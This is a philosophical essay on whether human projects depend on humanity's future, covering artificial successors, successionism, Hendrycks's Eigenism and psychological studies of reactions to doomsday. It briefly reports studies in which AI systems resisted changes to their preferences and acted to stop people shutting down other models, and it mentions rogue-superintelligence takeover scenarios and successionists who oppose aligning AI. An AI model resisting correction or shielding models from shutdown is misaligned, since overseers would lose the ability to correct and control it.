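The argument depends on premise 4, the comparison with biological offspring. Danaher suggests that artificial offspring could have better minds than ours and work without tiring or losing their resolve. They wouldn't need oxygen or food, and they could live long enough to travel between stars. They might therefore continue human projects after the sun destroys the earth.

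He adds that making robots would avoid some of the moral risks of having children. Women would not bear the burdens of pregnancy, and the robots might have a warning system instead of pain. These may be good reasons to build robots, but the premise is about how likely a collective afterlife is, and they don't make one any more likely.

Hardiness makes AI successors more likely to last once they exist. But people would first have to build them and give them values close enough to ours, and those values would have to survive later changes. Biological reproduction, by contrast, already works. Danaher answers doubts about feasibility by pointing to rapid progress in computing and robotics. He adds that nobody needs to live to see the result, as long as humanity commits to the project and has a high chance of success.

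He may not need premise 4. Suppose the human line has a 90 percent chance of lasting for some long period, and an artificial line has only a 20 percent chance of existing, sharing our values and lasting as long. The artificial line is a much worse bet, so premise 4 is false. But if the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one line lasts rises from 90 to 92 percent, which gives people some reason to build artificial offspring anyway.

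That reason disappears if building AI successors endangers humanity. If the project cuts humanity's chance of survival to 85 percent, the combined chance is 88 percent, which is lower than where people started. So Danaher could reach his conclusion from a weaker premise, but he would have to show that the project was safe enough. He sensibly says that people should proceed with care and needn't put the project ahead of everything else, but he doesn't estimate the danger.

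People could also try to make human beings hardier. Danaher replies that sufficiently altered humans would count as artificial offspring too, and that altering bodies nobody fully understands could hurt people. Building machines from scratch avoids that risk only if failed versions can't suffer.

Danaher argues that people could care as much about artificial successors as about human ones. In his version of Scheffler's asteroid example, the next generation will consist entirely of beings like Data, the android from Star Trek, and a meteor or a computer virus will destroy them thirty days after you die. Danaher expects this to cause about as much despair as the original example.

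Perhaps it would, but people with no other successors might dread losing the artificial ones and still think them second best, like Hiller's desert traveller with only one kind of fruit left. A better test would leave out the meteor and ask whether people in an infertile world would regain confidence in their work if they learned that beings like Data would follow them. Scheffler considered a similar question in his footnote about a new species and answered it doubtfully.

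### Preserving valued things or preserving valuing

Danaher assumes that successors should keep our projects going. In her commentary on Scheffler, Shiffrin asked whether people want the particular things they value to last, or valuing itself. According to *Shiffrin, Seana Valentine* (2014), a reader's summary of her essay, she points out that some valuable things ought to end and that values change. People may find it hard to watch new values replace old ones, but they don't despair. Shiffrin suggests that doomsday is different because valuable things would vanish "for no reason or for bad reasons", and the whole human practice of valuing and acting on reasons would stop.

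If people mainly want particular things to last, AI successors would have to go on performing the composer's music and speaking the teacher's language. An automated archive might do fairly well by this standard, even if nobody ever appreciated its contents, but a brilliant artificial civilization that had lost interest in the music and the language would fail.

If people instead want valuing to continue, successors could satisfy that wish even if they dropped the music and invented something else, provided they had good reasons. The archive alone would not satisfy it. But the successors would have to actually value things, which is much harder to establish than whether they play the music correctly.

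Shiffrin imagines a rational species that came after humans and "appreciated what we valued and why". She finds this less troubling than doomsday, even though every human would have died. That helps the case for AI successors, although an outcome can be less troubling than doomsday and still be regrettable. How the successors take over also matters. If AI systems displaced human musicians simply because they were cheaper, human music would end for a reason unrelated to its merits.

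In another of Shiffrin's examples, aliens created humanity recently and left false evidence of a long past. She thinks learning this would be unsettling, but not nearly as bad as learning that humanity had no future. If she is right, people depend more on those who come after them than on those who came before, though the example leaves open who has to come after.

### Successors as insurance

The idea that machines might inherit the earth is older than this debate. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in a 1994 article, both suggested that replacing humans with artificial successors could be good. Erler's *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024) describes a more cautious version by the philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, who propose AI successors as insurance in case something like runaway climate change or an uncontrolled pandemic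 were about to end humanity.

Erler worries that planning for AI successors means accepting extinction too quickly, and that people could better spend the money and effort on preventing it. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), who regard extinction as the worst case and don't want to hasten it, reply in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* that people can do both. Erler grants that making no plans for the worst case might be irresponsible.

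He has a stronger point about catastrophes that AI causes. A rogue superintelligence might seize the computers that the successors need. If people had friendly AI systems powerful enough to stop it, those systems could presumably save humanity as well. AI successors are therefore least reliable as a backup against one of the risks that people most want to protect against.

Lavazza and Vilaça suggested that an AI that destroyed humanity might be a tolerable successor. Erler doubts it, because the AI in the usual scenarios is a powerful tool pursuing a goal in a perverse way. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a system gives everybody cancer to find a cure sooner. That system would continue the cancer researcher's project in a form that would horrify her. Lavazza and Vilaça object that the word "rogue" makes a malfunctioning machine sound like a dishonest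 person, and point out that an AI built to prevent extinction could go wrong too. Both points are fair, but neither makes such a system a better successor.

### Whether successors must have experiences

Lavazza and Vilaça also seemed to allow that successors might carry on our psychology without being conscious. Erler thinks this is coherent, though it rests on disputed assumptions. If memories and desires are just states with a certain function in a mind, an unconscious machine could have them. If knowledge or achievement can be good for someone without being experienced, it could be good for the machine too. People might then survive human extinction as unconscious machines.

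Erler doubts that many people would choose extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, even if it meant finishing a novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He then imagines a world full of unconscious systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that keep advancing science and culture with nobody there to notice. It is hard to see this as the future that physicists and composers are working toward.

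Lavazza and Vilaça answer that a "zombie" AI, which blindly carries out orders, would not preserve the value of human beings. They want successors that would look after human heritage and create new forms of life that could become conscious. They also suggest hybrids that use brain organoids, small laboratory-grown models of the human brain. On this plan, the first successors could look after the composer's music without consciously experiencing it. That would be better for her than nothing, but it might be a long time before any conscious successors heard the music, and they might not like it.

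Danaher thinks the possibility that artificial offspring will feel nothing should trouble us no more than the possibility that future human beings will feel nothing. He points out that nobody can observe another person's consciousness directly, so we infer it from behaviour and by analogy with ourselves. We will have to do the same with artificial offspring.

We have better reason to expect consciousness in future humans than in AI successors. Future humans will have brains like ours, which gives us good reason to think they will be conscious, whatever they say or do. With AI systems, our evidence is mostly their behaviour, and that is weak evidence when engineers have trained a system to imitate people who talk about their feelings.

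Consciousness matters more to some projects than to others. An unconscious system could cure cancer for human patients as well as a conscious one could. But if unconscious successors replaced humanity, nobody would benefit from the discovery. The successors might not even value the knowledge. In 3:AM's *Death, afterlife, justice and value*, Scheffler describes valuing as a "syndrome of dispositions and attitudes", and a successor that could not feel hope or disappointment about physics would lack part of it. Danaher seems to recognize this, since he says Data would need his emotion chip.

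### Recent defenders of succession

Some people in and around the technology industry now go further than Danaher and welcome replacement. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox article, describes a symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences where such "successionists" were apparently in the majority. Its organizer, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, wants a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would gladly hand the future over to it. Successionists think that AI systems could become our moral superiors, and conclude that it would be wrong to hold them back or even to align them with human values.

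Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, compares AI systems to children. In a Wall Street Journal essay quoted by Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the essay's writer asked whether he would be at peace with AI systems wiping out humanity, Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

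Danaher would agree that successors need not share our DNA, but his argument requires them to share our values. Successionists who oppose alignment are rejecting the most obvious way to create such successors. An artificial civilization might be wiser than ours and still have no interest in continuing anything we are working on.

These views remain unusual. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to map arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that Yann LeCun, an optimist about AI risk, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treated human extinction as unacceptable but disagreed about forecasts and causes. Still, Zershaaneh Qureshi reports in a summary of an interview about AI developers that so few people can build the most advanced systems that their personal beliefs have unusual influence.

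*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an unflattering explanation of the idea's appeal. The risks of AI are painful to think about, and it may be a relief to see replacement as heroic or inevitable rather than catastrophic. This doesn't show that successionists are wrong, because a comforting belief can be true. But Danaher's argument is also comforting, which is a reason to examine it more carefully.

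A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, another LessWrong post, defends a milder position with the example of an improved forest. The commenter would happily let it replace many poorer forests, but not every forest on earth, because variety also has value. The value of variety is likewise a reason to add artificial civilizations while keeping ours.

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, also wants AI systems to help carry human life forward, but he explicitly opposes replacing humans with them. Like Altshuler, he builds on Parfit's idea that survival comes in degrees. He treats a person's identity as a pattern of information that includes her memories, relationships and projects, and he thinks she should care about others according to how much of that pattern they carry. To measure how good an outcome is for her, he multiplies each individual's wellbeing by their connectedness to her, a number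 from 0 to 1, and adds up the results.

In a simplified version of his formula for *c*, all carriers of a piece of the pattern share the credit for it equally. Suppose the cancer researcher's pattern has four pieces of equal size, and one is an unpublished idea that she has told only to an AI assistant. While she is alive, the assistant gets half the credit for that quarter, or 1/8. After she dies, it is the only carrier and gets the full 1/4. The assistant gets almost no credit for knowing general biology, because millions of people and machines know it too.

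So a single old assistant could preserve more of her than a million new machines. Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to communities. A vast population of generic AI systems would carry little of human history, and its members would share the credit for what they did carry, so adding more machines would not make up for losing humanity. He thinks AI systems should enter society gradually, through particular roles and lasting relationships, and have little autonomy until they have done so.

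The formula has an odd consequence for research. If a thousand scientists took up the researcher's idea, each would get a thousandth of the credit, so the total would be no higher than if one equally happy scientist had kept the idea in a drawer. Most researchers would prefer to have a thousand scientists take up their idea.

An AI without wellbeing also adds nothing to the sum, however much it remembers. Hendrycks doesn't say what wellbeing is. If it can consist of satisfied preferences, an unconscious successor might still add to the sum, but if it requires pleasure, Erler's objection applies again.

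### Whether successors would share our values

Danaher considers the objection that human values may depend on human bodies, and replies that engineers could give robots similar physical interactions with the world. He also argues that seeking knowledge, making art and relieving suffering don't seem to require a body that gets ill, since people mostly turn to such projects once they have met their basic needs. Finally, he suggests that successors' achievements might compensate for any human values they lacked.

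His reply is plausible for physics but less so for the relief of suffering, because he also proposes beings who may never feel pain. They might understand tumours better than any oncologist but see no urgency in treating them.

Some human projects might continue even if our successors cared nothing for them. *Should The Future Be Human?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It would still study physics, because that would help it make paperclips, but it might never make any art. The AI would use human physicists' results but take no interest in why they had wanted them.

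Human successors could also fail this test. Scheffler admitted in his reply to the commentators that things might be different if later people were "thoroughly and irredeemably depraved". But people have long experience passing values on to children and hardly any passing them on to machines.

If engineers do succeed in training an artificial civilization to treasure human music, its applause might seem worth no more than a paid audience's. Danaher discusses a related worry, that people would treat manufactured beings as inferior. He replies that a being's status should depend on what it is like now, not how it came to exist. Parents who use fertility treatment and select embryos also create children by design. One could say the same about values, since we don't usually think a daughter's love of music is fake just because her parents sang to her.

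But the daughter can grow up, hear other music and decide that her parents had poor taste. If engineers made it impossible for successors to give up our music, their keeping it would be no evidence that it was worth keeping. De Beauvoir's hope that others will freely take up what we have done would also be unfulfilled. But the more freedom successors had, the less certain we could be that they would continue our projects, and the weaker premise 4 would become. Parents face the same choice and generally accept the risk.

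Hendrycks proposes that AI systems should come to care about people through years of shared private history, in addition to any rules that engineers impose. An assistant that had worked beside the researcher for twenty years might then have its own reasons to finish what they had started. The idea is attractive but mostly theoretical so far. Hendrycks complains that companies are building general models that serve hundreds of millions of users without a deep connection to any of them.

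### The AI systems of 2026

Danaher's argument doesn't require present AI systems to qualify as artificial offspring, but they give some indication of how the effort to create such offspring is going. Of his conditions, they come closest to meeting the one about projects. *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%* (2026), an expert's essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center, describes AI systems mastering one skill after another. But doing research at people's request is different from caring whether it continues after they are gone.

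The evidence on values is mixed. The same essay describes present alignment methods as unreliable, and its author doubts that anyone will fix them in time. Hendrycks cites studies in which more capable systems had more coherent preferences and resisted arbitrary changes to them. Some also acted to stop people from shutting down other AI models. These systems may have something like values, but those values could be coherent without matching ours, and protecting other AI models from people is not an obvious sign that they match.

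Hendrycks also cites evidence that AI systems distinguish states that are better for them from states that are worse. He calls this functional wellbeing, but it doesn't show that the systems feel anything. The Astral Codex Ten post notes that consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, which AI systems lack. But nobody knows whether a machine would need brain waves to be conscious.

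The same post calls for successors who are distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a model can run at once, but it is unclear whether they would form anything like a society. Science depends on people who notice one another's mistakes, and copies of one model may tend to make the same ones. Most present systems also have no body and don't perceive the world as people do. Danaher wanted successors with abilities close to the human range, but the abilities of most present systems are far above it in some respects and below it in others.

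AI systems fall furthest short on hardiness, the quality that was supposed to make them better successors than children. An AI system in 2026 runs only as long as people supply the electricity and replace the chips. If humans became infertile tomorrow, the last generation would have to build machines that could maintain themselves before it could leave its projects to them.

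## What is known about how people react to a shortened or lost human future

An infertile generation might not care enough about its projects to build heirs to continue them. According to the afterlife conjecture, such a generation would lose confidence in much of what it does, and psychologists could in principle test this. Scheffler's own evidence is informal and, according to a profile in The Jewish Chronicle, comes from the many audiences he has spoken to about the end of humanity. But people who go to philosophy lectures aren't typical, and these audiences had just heard an argument for one answer.

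In a proper test, some people would imagine doomsday, others infertility or replacement by AI, and others an ordinary future, and all of them would then rate how worthwhile their own activities were. They would also need to be assured that somebody would look after them in old age. Hiller points out that in James's novel society breaks down partly because people hoard goods for their later years, and that in the film version factions keep fighting even after a child is born. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on doomsday or infertility, and the closest studies leave out replacement.

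Even a clear result would support only the attitudinal thesis, since people could be wrong about the worth of their own work.

### Reading that the world will end

The closest experiment tested nearly the opposite idea, because Kaslon, in *An existential function of doomsday*, suspected that believing in an approaching apocalypse gives some people a sense of meaning, particularly if they are cynical or dissatisfied with their lives. Kaslon recruited 202 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and measured their cynicism and whether they felt their lives lacked meaning. Participants then read an article with evidence that either the world or bookstores would soon come to an end, and rated how meaningful their lives felt.

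The results did not support Kaslon's hypothesis. They don't support Scheffler's either, because reading about the apocalypse could fail to help cynical people without making anyone's life feel emptier. The study is also a weak test of Scheffler's hypothesis, since people can read an article about the end of the world without believing it, and someone who had lost all faith in her research might still call her life meaningful because of her family.

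Kaslon, Abeyta and Routledge (2019), in *The Existential Function of Apocalyptic Beliefs*, tested whether a threatened sense of meaning affects people's beliefs about an apocalypse, rather than the reverse. Among 141 students, the threat made those who already found little meaning in life more inclined to believe that an apocalypse was coming. In a second study of 206 students, the researchers expected the threat to make cynical students keener on preparing for doomsday, but it didn't significantly change their views, and it made less cynical students less keen. Although these results are mixed, if a survey found that people who expect the end of the world were unusually listless, the listlessness might have come first.

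### The last days of a game world

Behaviour may be better evidence than ratings, and some behavioural evidence comes from an online game. In the winter of 2011–12 the Korean company XLGames ran a test version of *ArcheAge*, a massively multiplayer fantasy game. After about eleven weeks it deleted every character and all their possessions. In *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped*, Kang, Blackburn and colleagues (2017) analysed some 275 million records of what 81,174 players did. The title reverses a saying attributed to Martin Luther, that he would still plant his apple tree if the world were to go to pieces tomorrow.

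The study compared each player's last day with the days before it, using only players who had logged in on at least five days. An action counted as unusual if the player did it at least two standard deviations more or less than normal. About 41 percent of these players did something unusual on their last day.

Among players who stayed until the end, the clearest declines were in raising their characters' levels, changing their abilities and completing quests. They exchanged more messages, formed more groups and traded more items. Their public chat didn't become sadder, and only 334 players committed what counts as murder in the game in the last two weeks. This resembles what Wolf would expect, that people would give up some long-term goals but still enjoy each other's company. Kang and colleagues suggest that players level up mostly for later rewards rather than for enjoyment.

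However, players who had quit earlier, while the game world carried on without them, also stopped levelling up and completing quests on their last day. So this decline isn't specific to a shared ending. A character's level is useful only to its own player, and the game had no project like cancer research that others could have continued. The two groups differed more in how they treated other players. Attacks rose noticeably among the quitters but not among those who stayed, perhaps because those who stayed were more attached to the game.

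The players also presumably knew from the start that the company would delete their characters, yet they spent weeks improving them. But they lost only a game, and could play another the next day. The researchers say that it would be naive to expect real-world behaviour to match exactly, and that players may have got used to such endings in three earlier tests.

In the John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox*, Joseph Fridman describes a community that faced an ending, Hong Kong before its handover to China. The psychologists Laura Carstensen, Derek Isaacowitz and Susan Charles proposed in 1999 that people who feel their time is running out look for emotional comfort and old friends more than knowledge and new acquaintances. A study in Hong Kong before the handover found this shift among people of various ages, not just the old. If a last generation reacted similarly, friendship might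 flourish while scholarship declined. But people in Hong Kong could still expect to have grandchildren, and as Fridman notes, being the last generation of a political community is different from being the last of a species.

### How bad people think extinction would be

Psychologists have more often asked how bad extinction would be. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used Parfit's thought experiment with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Choosing the second and third means judging extinction uniquely bad, much worse than a disaster from which humanity could recover.

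The researchers gave other participants different versions of the story. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras. In another, it killed nobody but left 80 or 100 percent of people unable to have children. The researchers reminded a third group of the long-term consequences, and told a fourth that if humanity survived, it would have a very long and wonderful future. The table shows the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad, from samples of 1,251 British and 855 American adults.

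| Version of the story | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

The sterilization version is the closest to James's novel. When the scenario involved sterilization instead of killing, twice as many British participants saw the loss of humanity as the greater step down. The American increase was smaller and not quite statistically significant. Most people in both countries still chose the first step, which seems to be a problem for Scheffler. But sterilizing 80 percent of people would also ruin many couples' hopes of a family, and someone could think this terrible without considering humanity's future. Participants also weren't asked about their own activities. A person might think extinction only slightly worse than near-extinction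 and still see no point in finishing her dictionary if extinction were coming.

The large effect of a wonderful future fits Cholbi's suggestion that people may want humanity to continue because they expect later lives to be good. But only the wonderful-future version said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, so some participants may have been reacting to that loss. In a separate American survey of 183 people, Schubert and colleagues found that those who expected a better future also judged extinction to be worse, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.51.

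Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, and 143 people in China. Between 66 and 70 percent of each sample said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. The loss of progress is close to Knutzen's idea of unfinished business. But most participants were imagining a catastrophe full of suffering, and between a fifth and just over a quarter of each sample thought extinction would be neither good nor bad.

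People's sympathy for future strangers also has limits. In experiments described in Nautilus' *Yes, We Can Care About People Who Don’t Exist Yet*, the psychologists Coleman and DeSteno asked more than 1,000 participants to consider somebody who breaks an ankle or has breathing problems, either now or in 25 years. Participants accepted that pain is equally real whenever it happens but cared less about the future pain. Scheffler can reply that needing later generations to exist is different from sympathizing with their pain. The finding is harder to reconcile with the idea that ordinary altruism explains the reaction he conjectures.

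### Living on by other means

Altshuler's explanation was that humanity's future lets people survive a little through the traces they leave. If he is right, people who expect to survive more literally should need those traces less. A researcher quoted in PsyPost's *New study sheds light on the interplay between belief in an afterlife* (2021) reports a finding that roughly fits this prediction: people who believed in a religious afterlife seemed less motivated to seek a secular legacy. The researcher also offers another explanation, that many religions discourage earthly ambitions. He studied only North Americans.

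An experiment reported by the British Psychological Society also supports Altshuler. Participants who had imagined their own death were more likely to donate a book than those who had written about a typical day, but only if they had first written an inscription in it. Thinking about death apparently made them want to pass on something of themselves, though they could do that by giving the book to someone already alive.

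In *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues report five studies of how people react to news of humanity's end. In the first two, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant than others to an article predicting humanity's end. But in the other three, thinking about symbolic immortality (living on through something that outlasts you) made believers more resistant to evidence that humanity would end. So faith in a soul doesn't seem to make people indifferent to what they leave on earth. The studies also suggest that many people might refuse to believe the news, a reaction that Scheffler's scenarios leave out.

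In *Apocalypse Now*, Rihs, Brodwolf and Mast (2025) drew on terror management theory, which holds that people cope with the thought of death partly by identifying with a culture that will outlast them. The theory predicts that reminding people of death makes them defend their culture more strongly. Rihs and colleagues combined such reminders with an apocalyptic, a merely destructive or a neutral video. After the apocalyptic video, people reminded of death defended their culture less, even though death was more on their minds. Perhaps a culture offers little comfort once people imagine that it won't last, which is what Scheffler would expect of projects that aim to keep a tradition going.

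The theory's best-known effect may not be reliable. *The Psychology of Afterlife Belief*, an online overview, lists a 2010 analysis of 277 experiments in which reminders of death made people more defensive of their worldview. It also lists Many Labs 4, a 2022 project in which 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants failed to reproduce the effect.

### People who already expect the end

About a third of Americans believe the world will end within their lifetime, according to *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, a preprint by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues. Most of them presumably still go to work and look after their children. But they are poor counterexamples to Scheffler, because many of them expect something to follow the end, and he was speaking primarily for people who don't expect to survive their own deaths.

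The main study had 1,409 participants. The German broadcaster DW reports that people who feel there is no collective future are less likely to support policies that affect the whole community, such as higher taxes to pay for removing carbon from the atmosphere. Such policies may have lost their meaning for them. But a tax to benefit people who will never exist is also a waste of money, and someone could oppose it without feeling that anything else in her life mattered less.

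Economists would expect some of this behaviour even if people's projects lost none of their meaning. In the mathematical model from *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the risk of extinction always makes people more impatient, because it is better to consume things before the end comes. The risk of one's own death has a weaker effect, since having children can at least partly offset it. The model gives another reason why people might drop long projects, though it isn't evidence of how they behave.

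People may also adapt better than they expect. *World Beliefs Moderate the Effects of Trauma and Severe Illness* reviews research on whether terrible experiences change how people see the world in general. Holocaust survivors saw it as moderately less benevolent than comparable people did, and several other studies of major misfortunes found no link. People's general beliefs about the world are fairly stable, and events they expect to matter a great deal have only weak effects on those beliefs. This gives some support to Wolf's view that a last generation would recover, and a reason to distrust what people say when they first imagine humanity's end. But these survivors lived in a world where children were still being born, which Scheffler thinks people would need in order to recover.

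Reactions to AI would also be hard to study because the same news can threaten both a person's income and the point of her work. A biology student who changes course because she expects AI systems to take the research jobs may be worried only about money. To find out whether the work has lost its point for her, survey researchers would have to ask whether she would still want to do it if her salary were guaranteed.

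## Whether humanity's eventual end defeats the argument

Humanity will die out eventually, so people who expect the world to end in their lifetime disagree with most others mainly about the date. Johnston points out in Boston Review that even if people outlive the solar system, the universe's particles will one day be spread too thinly for anything recognizably human to exist. If present projects need a human future, and that future will end, it may seem that nothing anyone does has ever had a point.

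### Alvy Singer's homework

Scheffler and Johnston discuss a scene from Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* (1977). Alvy Singer, aged nine, has stopped doing his homework because he has read that the universe is expanding and will someday break apart. His mother asks why that is his business and tells him that Brooklyn is not expanding. A doctor tells him it won't happen for billions of years.

Scheffler thinks the scene is funny because the end is so far away. But his argument implies that Alvy might have a point if the universe were to end soon after Alvy's natural death, so he needs to explain why the date matters so much. He suspects that the joke also depends partly on our nagging sense that perhaps we should be worried too.

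Scheffler takes it as a fact that people mostly aren't worried by humanity's eventual end. They seem to need humanity to survive for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after their deaths, but they don't insist that it last forever. He isn't sure they have a reason for this. He guesses that people judge what matters on a much shorter timescale, and are confounded when they try to apply those judgments to billions of years.

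This explanation may account for people's calm, but it doesn't show that their calm is justified. If they are calm only because they fail to grasp the numbers, Alvy may be the only one who has understood the problem. The explanation also weakens Scheffler's evidence. He treats people's calm as a sign that an indefinitely long future is all they need, but confused people might be calm whatever they needed. A better answer would show that a distant end takes less away from present projects than a near one.

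### Life as a Ponzi scheme

Johnston doubts that a defender of the dependence claim can give that answer. He imagines futures in which humanity survives only as crime families fighting across the galaxy, as docile food for aliens, or as people who do nothing but take part in reality shows. He finds these at least as demoralizing as extinction, and in some moods more so. If demoralization is the test, present projects need later people to live worthwhile lives, not just to exist. Johnston isn't sure Scheffler would accept this stronger claim, but he can't see how anyone could comfortably accept only the weaker one, since the same kind of reaction supports both.

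The stronger claim, that worthwhile lives now require worthwhile lives later, implies that anyone's life can be worthwhile only if humanity never ends. Johnston once heard a mother at a dinner party say that people can't flourish unless they have children who flourish. By her standard, the last human beings won't flourish because they will have no children, so their parents won't have flourished either, and so on back to the first generation. The stronger claim leads to the same regress. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money and collapses when no new ones join.

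Johnston rejects the claim because people's lives already contain so much that is plainly good. Danaher sets out the argument in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and one of its premises is that it is implausible that our lives lack much of their value and meaning. Alvy would deny that premise, so the argument can't persuade him. But most people are surer that it is good to comfort a crying child than of any theory about the future, and they can reasonably reject a theory that implies otherwise.

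### How far back the loss goes

Whether humanity's eventual end defeats the argument depends on what a generation's projects require of later generations in order to have meaning. If they require only that later people exist, then only the last generation's projects fail the requirement, since every earlier generation has successors. If they require three later generations, only the projects of the last three generations fail.

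Suppose that a generation's projects get their value only from the value of the next generation's projects. The last generation's projects are then worthless, because no generation follows it. That makes the previous generation's projects worthless too, and so on back to the first generation, however many generations there are.

A chain letter needs endless successors, because its only point is to get other people to send more letters. Few human projects resemble it. A cancer researcher needs future patients, but she hopes to relieve their suffering, and Scheffler says relief from severe pain would matter even if humanity had no future. Her work therefore depends on a later good, but that good doesn't depend on anything later still. A teacher who passed on a language only so that her pupils could pass it on would be closer to the chain letter, but her pupils will presumably also use it to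 talk to each other. A project that people can complete wouldn't need endless successors either, and Knutzen believes science is such a project.

Scheffler says that many activities depend on humanity's future, and he allows exceptions, so Johnston's regress objection doesn't refute him. He also makes a more sweeping remark, which Johnston quotes, that without a future the idea of things mattering would lose its secure place in people's thinking. If this remark means that all value comes from later value, Johnston's objection defeats it, but the objection doesn't apply if the remark is a guess about how people's concepts would change.

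### A model of partial dependence

Danaher suggests that the value of one generation's projects depends only partly on the value of the next generation's. The effect of humanity's end would then fade as one goes back in time. A simple formula shows how this could work, though it is only an illustration, since nobody can measure these quantities:

V = a + b × (value of the next generation)

Here V is the value of a generation's projects, a is the value they have independently, and b is how much they depend on the next generation, from 0 (not at all) up to 1. The last generation has no successor, so the value of its projects is just a.

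If a is 0, the last generation has 0 and so does every generation before it, which is Johnston's regress. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the last generation has 1, the one before it has 1.5, and the one before that has 1.75. For earlier generations, the values approach a ceiling of 2 but never reach it. In general, the ceiling is a divided by (1 − b), so if a is 1 and b is 0.9, it is 10.

| Generations still to come | Value if b = 0.5 | Value if b = 0.9 |
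|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 8.9 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 9.95 |

The last generation has half of what an early generation has if b is 0.5, and only a tenth if b is 0.9. Wolf and Johnston would presumably favour a low figure, and someone who found James's novel convincing would favour a high one. But even at 0.9, humanity's eventual end barely affects people with fifty generations ahead of them, or about 1,500 years at thirty years to a generation. If b were 0.99, a generation would need roughly 14,000 years ahead of it to come within one percent of the ceiling, which is still far less than the billions of years that worried Alvy.

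So Alvy should do his homework, while a child in an infertile world might reasonably ask what homework was for. This is the justification that Scheffler's answer lacked, but it assumes that b is less than 1. If b is exactly 1, each extra generation adds as much as the last and the total has no ceiling, so any end, however distant, would take something away from people now.

On this model, Johnston's regress also appears to be worse than he says. He points out that a Ponzi scheme of value would need an infinite series of generations. But if a is 0 and b is 1, the formula is satisfied whether every generation has a value of 5 or every generation has a value of 0. An endless future would therefore permit value without explaining where that value came from.

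### Making a difference for long enough

In *Flourishing and Finitude*, Kauppinen (2014) replies to Johnston by asking how much future an activity needs. He calls this its meaning horizon, the point beyond which further generations make no difference to the activity's significance. He thinks that if a cure for cancer will help a hundred generations, the prospect of helping one more would not give the research any more point. He says that his commitment to what he does wouldn't change if he learned that humanity would end in 3,000 years.

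This is more plausible as a claim about what the research means to the researcher than about how much good it does. Patients in the hundred-and-first generation would suffer as much as anyone else. The model avoids a sharp cut-off by having each further generation add a little less than the one before.

Kauppinen recognizes that a limited horizon doesn't stop the regress by itself. The last generation's activities would still need something after it, so that generation couldn't flourish, which would in turn undermine the flourishing of the generation before. He therefore requires only that present activities have a realistic prospect of making a positive difference to later people, whether or not those people flourish. Activities could do this by helping later people, giving them something to appreciate, or keeping a tradition alive. The difference can be collective, so a musician whose songs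 nobody remembers may still have helped to pass music on.

On this account, the crime families are a depressing prospect because they wouldn't benefit from our sacrifices or continue our traditions, not because their own lives lack value. That seems right about at least some projects. A painkiller invented today would still have been worth inventing if it reached the people whom aliens raised for food, even though their lives would be terrible.

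Kauppinen also describes a "Reset Event", in which a natural catastrophe permanently destroys every trace of human activity and kills everyone except a few babies. Friendly animals or aliens rear them, and their descendants build new communities, perhaps with something like science and art, but without any link to ours. Kauppinen thinks this prospect should demoralize us about as much as doomsday. Humanity would survive and might even flourish, but almost nothing anyone had done would make any difference to it.

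Someone who loves humanity might disagree and find great comfort in the babies. But the example shows that most projects need more than for later people to exist, or even to flourish. The researcher's findings would be no more useful if the babies' descendants survived than if no one did.

Kauppinen also departs from Scheffler by requiring only a realistic prospect of a future, whereas the evaluative thesis requires an actual one. On his view, cancer research can have a point even if it helps nobody, provided that it might well have helped. If an asteroid that nobody could have foreseen prevented a cure, the search for one would still have had a point.

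He thinks the last generation could enjoy the present and help one another, but he doesn't think they could flourish as people now can at their best. The generation before them would do somewhat better, because its research and traditions could still benefit someone. He complains that Johnston's praise of simple joys resembles what Tolstoy called the Epicurean response to human finitude, "licking the honey" while one can. Yet he ends by recommending much the same thing to the last generation. He and Johnston still disagree about how much the rest of us would lose if simple joys were all we had.

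### What will matter in a million years

Alvy might reply that in a million years it won't matter whether he did his homework, however many generations benefit from it.

In "The Absurd" (1971), Thomas Nagel argues that if nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then by the same token nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that our present concerns won't matter then. He adds that if a person's happiness mattering today isn't enough to keep our concern for it from being absurd, its mattering in a million years wouldn't help. He also argues that nobody can know that it won't matter then whether someone is happy now without already knowing that it doesn't matter at all.

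This is a good answer to Alvy but not to the cancer researcher. She needs her work to matter in forty years, when it may matter a great deal, but she doesn't need it to matter in a million.

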